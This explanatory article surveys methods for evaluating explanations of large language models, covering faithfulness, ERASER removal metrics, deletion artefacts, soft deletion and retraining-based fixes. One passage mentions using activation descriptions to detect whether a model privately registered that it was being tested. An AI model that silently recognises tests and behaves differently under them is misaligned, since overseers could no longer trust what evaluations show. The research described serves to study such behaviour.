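# Why explanations of large language models are hard to evaluate

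## Kinds of explanation and the tests built for classifiers

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to present the behaviour of AI systems in terms people can understand. Much of its early work concerned classifiers, models that sort an input into one of a few fixed categories, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, write text instead. People also want explanations of these models to find faults, carry out audits and decide whether to rely on an answer, and an inaccurate explanation can mislead them in any of these tasks. Testing explanations has therefore become a research subject of its own, but most of the standard tests come from the work on classifiers. The survey *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that explanation techniques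 made for older models often fail to transfer directly to language models.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. A program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until the reply is complete. For a prompt $x$ and a reply of $T$ tokens, the probability of the whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

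$$P(\text{reply} \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x) \times P(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \cdots \times P(y_T \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{T-1})$$

Here $y_1$ is the first token of the reply, $y_2$ is the second, and so on. The vertical bar means "given". Each factor is the probability of one token, given the prompt and all the reply tokens before it.

The text a model writes depends on how the program picks each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, often from a shortlist. Top-p sampling, for example, keeps only the most probable tokens that together reach a set share, say 90%. Suppose that after "The film was" a model gives "good" a probability of 0.4, "great" 0.3, "dull" 0.2 and everything else 0.1. Greedy decoding writes "good" every time. Sampling from the full list writes "dull" in about one run out of five, and the rest of the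 review then continues from "dull". The same model and prompt can therefore produce two opposite reviews, and an explanation of either one applies only to that draw. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) lists its scores for eight models separately for greedy decoding and for top-p sampling.

A classifier reads a review once and returns one set of probabilities, perhaps 0.90 for "positive" and 0.10 for "negative". None of its output becomes part of its input. When a language model generates a reply, the program picks one token at a time and adds each one to the model's input.

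### Forms of explanation

*Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes explanations of a particular output from explanations of a model's inner workings. Attributions, free-text explanations and chains of thought concern particular outputs.

An attribution gives each part of the input a score for its influence on the output. The simplest method is to delete one word at a time and record how much the output changes. Other methods use gradients, the rates at which the output changes with small changes in the input. LIME, a widely used method, fits a simple model to the original model's behaviour on variations of the input. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), gives a fact-checking example in which a model must decide whether a passage supports the claim that the Rodney King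 riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. An attribution might give its highest scores to "Rodney", "California" and "USA". Scores for single words don't show the match between "the most populous county in the USA" in one text and "Los Angeles County" in the other, which is much of what matters here, so some attribution methods score pairs of phrases.

A free-text explanation gives the reason in ordinary sentences. For the same case, it might read, "The riots took place in Los Angeles County, which has more residents than any other county in the country." It can include facts that are not in the input, such as the ranking of counties by population. A second model can write the explanation, or the model under study can explain its own output, which researchers call a self-explanation.

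Chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, such as "The passage places the riots in Los Angeles County. That county is the most populous in the USA. So the passage supports the claim." The wording may be nearly the same as in a free-text explanation. But each token depends on the text before it, so the reasoning can change the answer, while an explanation written after the answer cannot. Researchers have to test whether the reasoning did in fact shape the answer.

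Prose can also describe a model's internal parts. A neuron is a small unit in the network, and its activation is the number it outputs for a given token. In *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) describe the usual procedure, in which researchers collect the text fragments that activate a neuron most strongly and another language model summarises what the fragments share in a label, such as "legal clauses" or "references to the 1980s". A single label often fits badly because a neuron may respond to several unrelated kinds of text.

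Newer methods put a whole set of activations into words without first breaking it into parts (surveyed in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, built at the AI company Anthropic. One language model turns the activations into a short text, a second tries to rebuild the activations from that text alone, and both are trained to make the reconstruction accurate. The researchers gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it", and the descriptions mentioned a rabbit before the model had written the rhyme. The descriptions also contained false details, and a second run on the same activations can give a different description because the describing model generates its text by random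 sampling.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and utility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what led the model to its output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a reader. Sun adds utility, which is how much an explanation helps a person reach a goal, such as deciding when to accept a model's output.

An explanation can have any of these qualities and lack the others. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may act on reasons that played no part in the prediction, and the more plausible it is, the less likely anyone is to notice. One common source of such explanations, they write, is a text generator trained on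 explanations written by people. The generator learns what people find convincing, but nothing in that training ties its explanations to the model whose decisions they are supposed to explain.

Their example of a useful but unfaithful explanation is an imaginary system that colours words in the input, supposedly by importance. It colours random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users trust the answers that come with sensible-looking colours, so they make better decisions with the system than without it. But every colour misrepresents what mattered to the model, so better decisions by users are not evidence of faithfulness.

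A faithful explanation can also look like nonsense. If a film-review classifier has learned, through some accident of its training data, to mark every review containing the word "Friday" as positive, then an attribution that puts nearly all its weight on "Friday" is faithful. An engineer looking for the fault would find it very useful, but an ordinary user would probably take it for an error in the explanation.

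When Jacovi and Goldberg wrote their paper, researchers mostly treated faithfulness as a yes-or-no property and usually tested it by looking for a counterexample. For instance, they might build two models that give the same predictions and show that an explanation method describes them differently. Jacovi and Goldberg object that this search will almost always succeed. An explanation approximates a much larger computation and loses information, so the two must diverge on some inputs. Practically every method would therefore be judged "not faithful", which doesn't help anyone choose between them.

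They propose grading faithfulness instead, either by model and task or by input. Under the first approach, a method might be graded faithful enough for film reviews but too unreliable for question answering. Under the second, a user could know how far to trust the explanation of a particular decision. The judge in the reoffending example needs the grade by input, because a method can be faithful on average over thousands of defendants and still be unfaithful for the one in court. They do not settle how much faithfulness is enough, and they leave the exact definition of the grades for the field to work out.

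### The ERASER formulas

The best-known graded measures come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the passages that support each correct label. Both measures are removal tests: they delete parts of the input and record what happens to the model's output. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that model $m$ gives to its predicted label $j$ on input $x$, and let $r$ be the words that the explanation picks out as important. Then

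$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the input without the important words. Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability when those words go, and a high value is good. Sufficiency is the drop when only those words stay, and there a low value is good, which the name does not suggest.

Suppose a classifier gives the review "The plot drags in places, but the acting is superb and I loved the ending" a 0.90 probability of being positive, and an attribution highlights "superb" and "loved". The probability falls to 0.35 when those two words are removed and is 0.85 when only those two words are kept.

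- Comprehensiveness: 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55
- Sufficiency: 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05

Both scores support the attribution. The two words account for most of the prediction, and the rest of the review adds little. Neither score depends on whether the reviewer actually liked the film, nor should it, because an explanation can be faithful even when the prediction is wrong.

Each formula can mislead in a way that the other partly corrects. An attribution that highlights the whole review gets a perfect sufficiency of zero and explains nothing. A review that also praised the music and the script might still score 0.88 after "superb" and "loved" are deleted. Comprehensiveness would then be only 0.02, although the classifier did use both words. Evaluators therefore have to control the number of highlighted words. DeYoung and colleagues fix it at the average length of the human highlights in each dataset, or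 else remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and average the drops. Values can also be negative, which means that the model became more confident with less text. For comprehensiveness, that counts against the explanation.

The scores below are averages on film reviews, with the same classifier used for every explanation method. Agreement measures how well the word scores match the human highlights (higher is better). Attention refers to weights inside the model that control how strongly it draws on each word.

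| Source of the word scores | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention agreed best with people but had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three real methods. LIME agreed with people hardly better than chance but led on both removal tests. So the gap between plausibility and faithfulness appears in measurements as well as in thought experiments. LIME's lead calls for some caution because LIME works much as the tests do, by altering the input and checking how the prediction changes.

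### What the formulas need

DeYoung and colleagues state that their definition assumes a classification setting. In that setting, there is one output to explain, the model gives that output a probability, the input still means something when shortened, and the task stays the same throughout the test.

A language model's reply is a series of outputs, one per token. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability for Large Language Models*, point out that each token prediction can be treated as a classification over the vocabulary, so the formulas can be applied one token at a time. But a 300-token reply then has 300 explanations, and none of them necessarily answers the user's question, which is usually about the whole reply. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, shows that the explanation of a single token also depends on which question is asked.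 When a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", much of the credit for making "noir" the likely next token belongs to "Le chien est", which the model had just written. But the part of the prompt that accounts for "noir" is "black".

Nguyen measured the difference on 120 factual questions, using one language model and one gradient-based attribution method. The model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the total attribution and the user's question 25%, while most of the rest went to formatting tokens. When Nguyen restricted attribution to the prompt, the ranking of the prompt tokens also changed, and only about half of the top five stayed the same. The answers were at most 16 tokens long, so the shares may be quite different for long replies. The practical risk is that someone tracing an invented fact in a summary may find most of the attribution on the summary's own preceding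 words and wrongly conclude that the source document played no part.

Probabilities are also hard to work with. If each of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole reply has a probability of about 0.00003, and a difference between two numbers of that size is harder to interpret than the 0.55 in the film review example. Logarithms make such numbers manageable, but the choice of scale affects the attribution. In Nguyen's experiment, two rankings of the prompt tokens for the same output token, one based on its probability and the other on the logarithm, had a correlation of only 0.47. Some companies do not reveal their models' probabilities at all.

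Removing two words may turn an instruction into a different one, but a film review would still be more or less a film review. Removal tests also treat each word's contribution as independent, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg identify but do not endorse. In "not bad", for example, neither word's contribution makes sense without the other. The sentences of a free-text explanation need not correspond to particular words of the input, so there may be nothing to delete. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the standard metrics cannot be applied directly to such explanations.

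The last requirement is easy to overlook because classifiers meet it automatically. Their labels are set before the test begins, and the classifier chooses among them for every input. A language model may be asked to translate a text, plan a trip or repair a program, and a test designed for one of these tasks has no obvious scoring rule for the others.

### Why there is usually no true explanation to compare with

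The simplest test would be to compare an explanation with the correct one. Zhao and colleagues note that for large language models the correct one is usually inaccessible. At least the model's developers can inspect its computation, but it consists of an enormous amount of arithmetic, none of which is labeled with reasons in human terms.

Human highlights cannot supply the missing ground truth. In DeYoung and colleagues' film-review data, annotators agreed well with each other about which passages support a label (0.71 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But they were judging the review, and a classifier can reach the same label in a different way. Jacovi and Goldberg would keep human judgement out of tests of faithfulness altogether, because people who understood the model well enough to recognise a faithful explanation would not need one. Zhao and colleagues, however,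 list human evaluation, along with artificial datasets, among the possible ways around the lack of ground truth. Jacovi and Goldberg have the better argument, since a reader's approval measures how plausible an explanation seems rather than how faithful it is to the model.

Evaluation is harder still for open-ended text, which has no agreed human highlights. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) instead compares its attributions with those of other large language models, on the grounds that these models generate text in a similar way. Such agreement has some value as a check for gross errors, but two models can make the same mistake about a third.

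Descriptions of internal activations have the same problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know whether their method could detect when a model had internally registered a test situation without mentioning it. They acknowledge that no ground truth exists for this, so they rely on indirect checks. In the rhyming experiment, they replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description and changed the related words, converted the edited text back into activations, and used the difference to alter the model's state. The rhyme changed as they had predicted in about half the attempts. This is fair evidence that the description captured something the model used to choose its rhyme, but it does not show that the rest of the description is accurate.

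## Why deleting parts of a prompt misleads for text generators

Researchers still use removal tests on language models, adapted to generated text. They choose which part of the reply to explain, such as one token or a whole sentence. Then they delete the parts of the prompt that an attribution ranks highest and measure how much less probable the chosen text becomes. A large drop counts in favour of the attribution. But the probability can also drop because the shortened prompt is strange, and it can stay high even though the model did use the deleted words.

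### The test step by step

A typical recent version comes from Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*. Their own attribution method, CAGE, follows influence from the prompt to the output through the text that the model wrote in between. Older methods count only the direct influence of the prompt on each output token. To compare the two approaches, Walker and Ewetz score whole sentences of the prompt and then proceed as follows:

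1. Rank the prompt's sentences by their attribution scores.
2. Replace the top sentence with end-of-sequence tokens, which normally mark where a text stops.
3. Measure the probability that the model now gives to the original output.
4. Replace the next sentence as well, and continue until none is left.
5. Plot the probability against the share of the prompt deleted, and compute the area under the curve. A smaller area means a faster drop and counts as higher faithfulness.

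Suppose the prompt is "Mia had 12 apples. She gave 4 to Tom. The weather was warm. How many apples does Mia have left?" The model gives the reply "Mia has 8 apples left" a probability of 0.80. One attribution ranks the gift to Tom first and the weather last, while another ranks the weather first. The probabilities might then fall like this:

| Sentences deleted | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
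| Gift first | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Weather first | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.35 |

The attribution that starts with the gift wins, as it should.

CAGE beat the older approach in all 80 comparisons in the paper's main results. However, one of the scoring methods that Walker and Ewetz combined with CAGE works the same way as the test: it replaces sentences with end-of-sequence tokens and records the drop in probability. On maths problems with the model Qwen 3 8B, this method had an area of 0.154, compared with 0.196 for integrated gradients, a gradient-based method (lower is better). Walker and Ewetz had also inserted irrelevant sentences into these problems to check how well each attribution covered the relevant ones. Integrated gradients did better on coverage, scoring 0.580 against 0.425 for the deletion-based method (higher is better). The coverage score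 isn't conclusive either, because it assumes that the model draws about equally on every relevant sentence. Still, a method that resembles the test probably has an advantage in it.

Evaluators who delete parts of the prompt also have to decide what to do with the reply. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which studies models that read both images and text, replaces question tokens with padding (filler tokens) and leaves the generated tokens unchanged. This makes the measurement repeatable, but the reply may contain the deleted information. If the model wrote "Mia had 12 apples and gave away 4, so she has 8 left", then "8" remains likely without the prompt's first two sentences, because the reply still contains "12" and "4".

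### Prompts unlike anything in training

An input is out-of-distribution when it differs markedly from the model's training data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a model's behaviour on such inputs as extrapolation. It cites work by Sara Hooker and colleagues showing that extrapolation alone can make an attribution appear faithful in a removal test.

The problem is worse for text generators than for some older language models. Those older models learned by filling in blanks, so their text had gaps throughout training, whereas a text generator learns to predict the next token of intact text. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how deletions affect two versions of Google's small model Gemma, a general instruction-following model and one they had fine-tuned (trained further) on the test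 task. They counted an altered film-review sentence as out-of-distribution if the model assigned it a lower probability than 99% of the original sentences. The ranges below cover three attribution methods, which determined which words to alter.

| Treatment of the important words | Instruction-following model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Erase them | 20–81% | 0.3–2.3% |
| Replace them with a mask token | 93–99% | 0–0.5% |
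| Replace them with an "unknown word" token | 97–100% | 0.6–1.8% |
| Let a small editor model rewrite them | 1.3–2.6% | 0.4–1.3% |

Nearly every masked sentence was abnormal for the instruction-following model, which is the closer of the two to a chatbot. Erasing the words chosen by one gradient method made 20% of sentences abnormal, while erasing those chosen by KernelSHAP, a method related to LIME, made 81% abnormal. This wide range is a problem because a removal test that compares the two attributions also compares two amounts of damage to the text.

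The verdict can depend on how the evaluator deletes words. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, give the example of a review that reads "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie". A model gives it a 0.78 probability of being positive, and gives an empty review 0.50. An attribution highlights "gorgeous" and "seductive". With the other words deleted, the probability is 0.72, so the two highlighted words preserve most of the original signal:

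$$\frac{0.72 - 0.50}{0.78 - 0.50} = 0.79$$

If the evaluator instead replaces the other words with words from other reviews, the input becomes "gorgeous a seductive an". The probability is 0.61 and the preserved share is only 0.39. Basu and Chakraborty also compare the highlighted words with 50 random selections of the same size. In this example, the highlighted words score better than 92% of the random selections when the other words are deleted, but better than 68% when they are replaced.

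The comparison covered seven language models and four datasets. The gap between deletion and replacement was largest on a task in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Attention-based attributions for a Llama 3.2 model beat random selections 86% of the time with deletion but only 43% with replacement. On long film reviews, replacement gave the higher figure for most models, perhaps because deleting 80% of a long review leaves very little that resembles a review.

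A high raw score can also come solely from the damage done by deleting text. In a separate set of 120 comparisons, on the reasoning steps of larger models, Basu and Chakraborty checked ERASER-style comprehensiveness scores against their own results. The verdicts differed in 53 cases, and in 49 of these the ERASER-style score was favourable although the explanation did not clearly beat random deletions. One explanation had a comprehensiveness of 0.95 because deleting almost anything upset the output, yet it beat random deletions only 19% of the time.

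*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that an unnatural prompt can make a model refuse to answer. The probability of the original answer then drops sharply, whichever words the evaluator deleted. Deletion has little effect, by contrast, when the model learned the answer in training. If a prompt says that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and then asks for the city, deleting the statement will hardly change the reply. The removal test can't show whether the attribution was wrong to highlight the statement, or whether the model did use it and relied on its training once the statement was deleted.

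### Subwords, samples, targets and thresholds

*Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) lists 17 challenges for attributions of generated text. Six concern the test data, four the design of explanations and seven their evaluation. The paper illustrates them with examples but does not measure how often each one changes a result.

Some problems with deletion start with the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), which may split "Himalayas" into "Himal" and "ayas", and "grandpa" into "grand" and "pa". If an evaluator deletes "ayas", the model can probably still work out the word from "Himal", so "ayas" seems unimportant. Deleting "pa" from "My grandpa went to Himalayas" leaves "My grand went to Himalayas", which introduces a new word instead of removing one. Amara and colleagues suggest averaging the scores of tokens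 from the same word, or treating the word as one unit from the start.

Splitting words into smaller pieces does not explain everything, though. Basu and Chakraborty found that attention-based attributions for the older model GPT-2 beat random selections 65% of the time in Hindi but only 16% in French, even though GPT-2's tokenizer breaks Hindi into far smaller pieces.

When a model samples its next word, the score a deleted word gets depends on which next word was drawn. For example, suppose a model continues "My sister went to the park and saw a" with "dog" at probability 0.30 and "friend" at 0.10. Without "park", the probabilities are 0.12 and 0.15. The score for "park" is the drop in the drawn word's probability, so it is 0.18 if the program drew "dog" and −0.05 if it drew "friend". Amara and colleagues propose explaining the whole distribution over likely next words instead of the one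 word that was drawn.

An evaluator can also have the model write a new reply after each deletion, as *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* does, and score whether the new reply still supports the original sentence. The evaluator then has to compare meanings instead of probabilities, and some of the difference between the two replies may be due to chance.

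Some of the words a model generates are poor tests of an explanation. After "My grandmother is", a model may well write "a", mostly because English grammar makes an article likely there. Many deletions leave "a" about as likely as before, so good and bad attributions get similar scores. The next content word, such as "loving", is a better target because earlier words can substantially change how likely it is. Amara and colleagues would let people choose which words to explain. This brings human judgement into the test, but people would not judge which explanation is faithful, the practice Jacovi and Goldberg object to.

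The same attribution can do well or badly on sufficiency, depending on the threshold an evaluator sets for keeping words. Suppose a model continues "After dinner they are not" with "hungry", and an attribution gives "not" a score of 0.60, "dinner" 0.45 and every other word less than 0.15. A threshold of 0.4 keeps "dinner not", but a threshold of 0.5 keeps only "not", which gives the model little basis for predicting "hungry". Keeping a fixed percentage of words avoids an arbitrary cut-off, but some outputs depend on a single word and others on many.

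Several of the remaining challenges concern tests that reword the prompt. An evaluator might test sensitivity to grammar by replacing "their friends" with "them" in "The students saw their friends after class". But the new sentence no longer identifies whom the students saw, so the explanation could change because the meaning changed.

### Soft deletion

In 2023, Zhixue Zhao and Nikolaos Aletras introduced two measures that don't need a threshold, normalized soft sufficiency (Soft-NS) and normalized soft comprehensiveness (Soft-NC). Instead of deleting the top words, the evaluator deletes words at random, with probabilities set by the attribution. Zhao and Boxuan Shan applied the measures to text generators in 2024. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) describes how the measures work and identifies a bias in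 both.

Each token has an attribution score $s_i$ between 0 and 1 and an embedding $x_i$, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. To compute Soft-NS, the program keeps each embedding with probability $s_i$ and otherwise sets it to zero:

$$x'_i = e_i x_i, \qquad e_i \sim \text{Bernoulli}(s_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is 1 if the token stays and 0 if it goes. The program then compares the model's next-token probabilities before and after the deletion, using the Hellinger distance:

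$$H(P, P') = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \sqrt{\sum_v \left(\sqrt{p_v} - \sqrt{p'_v}\right)^2}$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Because it covers the whole distribution, it does not depend on which next token the program happened to draw. The two measures are

$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\; D_0 - D_{\text{keep}})}{D_0} \qquad\qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{D_{\text{remove}}}{D_0}$$

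$D_0$ is the distance between the original output and the output when every embedding is zero. $D_{\text{keep}}$ is the distance when high-scoring tokens tend to stay. For $D_{\text{remove}}$, the program keeps each token with probability $1 - s_i$, so high-scoring tokens tend to be removed. If $D_0$ is 0.60, $D_{\text{keep}}$ is 0.15 and $D_{\text{remove}}$ is 0.36, then Soft-NS is 0.75 and Soft-NC is 0.60. Higher values are better for both, unlike in ERASER, where a lower sufficiency score is better.

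The bias comes from the average size of the scores. If an attribution for a 100-word review gives "superb" 0.9 and every other word 0.1, the program will keep about 11 words. An attribution that gives every word 0.5 doesn't show which words matter, but the program will keep about 50 of them, so the model's output will probably stay closer to the original. Huang and Chan found the same effect with the model Llama on film reviews from IMDb. The table shows some of their results, including those for their own method, Grad-ELLM.

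| Source of the scores | Soft-NS | Soft-NC | Words kept on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 0.138 | 0.013 | 62 |
| Random | 0.132 | 0.005 | 80 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.087 | 0.006 | 20 |
| Attention | 0.052 | 0.004 | 17 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.032 | 0.004 | 8 |

Random scores had a much higher Soft-NS than DeepLIFT, an established attribution method, but they also kept four times as many words. Grad-ELLM's lead is equally hard to interpret because it kept about three times as many words as DeepLIFT.

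Their correction makes every attribution keep the same expected share of words, $\pi$. It raises all the scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each attribution and input so that the average comes out right:

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

where $m$ is the number of tokens. For scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the average is 0.5. If the target is 0.3, $\alpha$ is about 2.75 and the new scores are roughly 0.75, 0.15 and 0.002. The order of the words does not change. Huang and Chan repeat the test for 19 values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95, with 15 random deletions at each value, and take the area under the resulting curve. For open-ended replies, they do this at every fifth generated token and average the results, so words like "a" count as much as any other.

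With the correction, random scores came last on average for sufficiency on all three models tested, as they should under a sound measure. For comprehensiveness, they did not come last on any model. On the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, random scores averaged 0.377, slightly ahead of DeepLIFT (0.370), integrated gradients (0.366) and one other gradient method (0.372).

Those methods may be missing the words that matter most. But the measure also looks doubtful, because a partly zeroed prompt can shift the output further than a completely zeroed one, which pushes Soft-NC above 1. On a dataset of yes-or-no questions, the average scores for one of the smaller models ranged from about 1.6 to 2.4. Zeroed embeddings evidently do more than remove information. Huang and Chan acknowledge that the altered inputs may still differ from natural text, so the fixed retention rate makes the comparison fairer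 but doesn't solve the out-of-distribution problem.

### When the model's scores are too coarse

Removal tests also need an output score that responds to small changes, which an early study of ChatGPT lacked. In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) asked the model to classify 100 film-review sentences and rate the importance of each word. They compared these self-explanations with LIME and with occlusion, which deletes one word at a time. They had no access to the model's token probabilities, so they asked it to write down its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. The model sometimes refused to judge incomplete sentences, so the prompt also told it to do its best whether or not the sentence made sense.

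The model wrote its confidence as round numbers that hardly changed as words were deleted. Its confidence that "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever" was positive was 0.90. It stayed at 0.90 without "ever", fell to 0.80 without "greatest", and was still 0.80 when only "One of the, movies" remained. It then dropped to 0.50 and stayed there until only a comma was left. Deleting a single word made no difference for 82.6% of words when the model explained before classifying, and for 54.5% when it classified first.

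As a result, the explanation methods scored nearly the same. In the version where the model classified first, LIME and the self-explanations both had a comprehensiveness of 0.27, and their sufficiency scores were 0.20 and 0.22. Yet the methods often disagreed about which words mattered. Huang and colleagues suggest that the metrics may have been too weak to separate good explanations from bad ones, though all the explanations might also have been mediocre. The study covers one model from 2023 on one simple task, so it is now mainly of historical interest. But the difficulty remains wherever a company withholds token probabilities and evaluators have to rely on numbers that the model writes.

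### Repairs and what they cost

The easiest fix is to compare every attribution with random deletions and to use more than one way of deleting, as Basu and Chakraborty recommend. This takes minutes and leaves the model unchanged. The result is more credible if the deletion methods agree, but if they disagree, the evaluator learns only that the result is uncertain, not which figure to believe. The altered text also remains unnatural, whether it reads "gorgeous seductive" or "gorgeous a seductive an".

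Replacing words with natural text deals more directly with the strangeness of prompts that have missing words. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh mask the 10% of words that an attribution method ranks highest, then have an editor model fill the gaps so as to change the predicted label. If the label stays the same, they mask another 10%, up to half the text. The best method needs the fewest masked words. On short film reviews with the fine-tuned Gemma model, a simple gradient method needed 33.5% of the words masked on average. KernelSHAP needed 44.1%, barely less than the 44.6% for random selection. On news articles, all the methods were close to random.

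The editor kept most sentences normal, as the earlier table shows, but it is a second model that someone has to check. Replacing a word also tests something different from deleting it. If the editor turns "superb" into "dull", the label may change because "dull" was added, not because "superb" was removed. A paragraph of advice or a travel plan also has no opposite label for the editor to target.

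In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed a method called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The evaluator goes through the training data, deletes the words that an attribution ranks highest, trains a new model on what is left and measures how far accuracy falls. Because the new model has learned from texts with the same kinds of gaps, a fall in accuracy is more likely to mean that the deletions removed useful information.

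ROAR trains a new model for each combination of attribution method and share of words deleted. Five methods at five deletion levels would take 25 training runs, which is hardly feasible for a large language model. The results also describe the new models rather than the original. If the evaluator deletes "superb" from every review, a new model may learn to rely on "loved" and remain just as accurate, even though the original model relied on "superb". Basu and Chakraborty raise a similar objection to F-Fidelity, which fine-tunes the model on altered inputs and takes hours for each dataset. F-Fidelity tests the fine-tuned model, but an auditor usually needs to know about the model people are using.

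This objection disappears if the developer trains the model to handle deletions before anyone uses it. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) did this for models that fill in blanks, by masking random words during fine-tuning. A model given only masks should do about as well as always guessing the most common label. Models fine-tuned with masks reached that level, while ordinary fine-tuned models did worse, a clear sign that the masks had disrupted their predictions. Fine-tuning with masks did not reduce accuracy on the real tasks, but it took up to about twice as many passes through the training data and was unstable on two tasks.

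Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, extend the idea to a text generator trained from scratch. They work at the company Guide Labs, and their model, Steerling-8B, learns by restoring masked tokens in text. They also turn the requirement into a definition. An attribution is faithful, for a given set of changes to the input, if it meets two conditions:

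- Agreement: the scores predict the effect of each change to within a stated tolerance.
- Validity: training has prepared the model for the changed inputs.

The effect is a change in the output token's logit, which is its raw score before the model converts scores into probabilities. If $\hat{\Delta}$ is the change that the attribution predicts, $\Delta$ the change that the evaluator observes and $\xi$ the tolerance, agreement requires

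$$|\Delta - \hat{\Delta}| \le \xi$$

Suppose an attribution predicts that masking "superb" will lower the logit for "positive" by 2.0, and the logit actually falls by 1.7. With a tolerance of 0.5, the attribution passes. But if the model has never seen a mask token, the comparison is invalid however close the two numbers are. Most of the removal tests described above are invalid in this way. The definition also allows degrees of faithfulness, since the evaluator chooses the tolerance.

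The drawback is that a developer has to plan for all this before training begins. Steerling-8B was trained on about 1.35 trillion tokens, and its average benchmark score is within roughly 10% of those of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. This is a modest drawback for a new model, but the approach doesn't help anyone who has to explain an existing one.

There is less evidence for the input attributions themselves. The four interpretability metrics that Madsen and colleagues define all concern the model's internal concepts, not how well the input scores predict the effect of masking a word. The researchers compute those scores with integrated gradients, which follows a straight line from the embedding of the mask token to the embedding of the real word. Training used either the mask or the word, never a blend of the two, although the researchers describe the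 points along this line as states on which the model was trained. Validity is therefore less certain for the line than for plain masking. Training on millions of masked sentences also does not prevent a model from answering "Paris" from memory when the sentence about the Eiffel Tower is masked.

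## Deciding whether two generated texts mean the same

When an evaluator deletes part of the input, a classifier returns a new probability for the same label, but a language model returns new text. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are differences between numbers, so the evaluator needs a number for how closely the new reply matches the original. Several measures can provide one, and the choice of measure can determine whether an explanation passes the test.

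Suppose a prompt reads, "Maria has a bacterial infection. She is allergic to penicillin. Which antibiotic should she take? Answer briefly." The model replies, "Give Maria azithromycin instead of amoxicillin." Amoxicillin is a type of penicillin and azithromycin is not, so the advice fits the allergy. An attribution ranks the allergy sentence highest. To test it, the evaluator deletes that sentence and runs the model again. The new reply might be one of these:

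- Paraphrase: "She should avoid amoxicillin and take azithromycin."
- Swap: "Give Maria amoxicillin instead of azithromycin."

The paraphrase would be evidence against the attribution, because the advice stays the same without the allergy sentence, while the swap would be evidence for it. A measure that rates the swap as closer to the original than the paraphrase is would reverse these conclusions.

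Researchers often say that such a comparison should be semantic rather than syntactic. "Semantic" refers to content. "Syntactic" here usually refers to the exact words and their order, though strictly it refers only to grammar. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), by Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar, distinguishes three kinds of equivalence. Lexically equivalent texts use exactly the same symbols, syntactically equivalent sentences have the same grammatical form, and semantically equivalent texts have the same meaning. The swap is syntactically equivalent to the original reply, and the paraphrase is semantically equivalent to it.

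### Matching words

The simplest measure is exact match, which gives 1 if the two texts are identical and 0 otherwise. It works when the answer is a single number or name. Here it gives 0 to both replies, so it counts the paraphrase as a change of advice.

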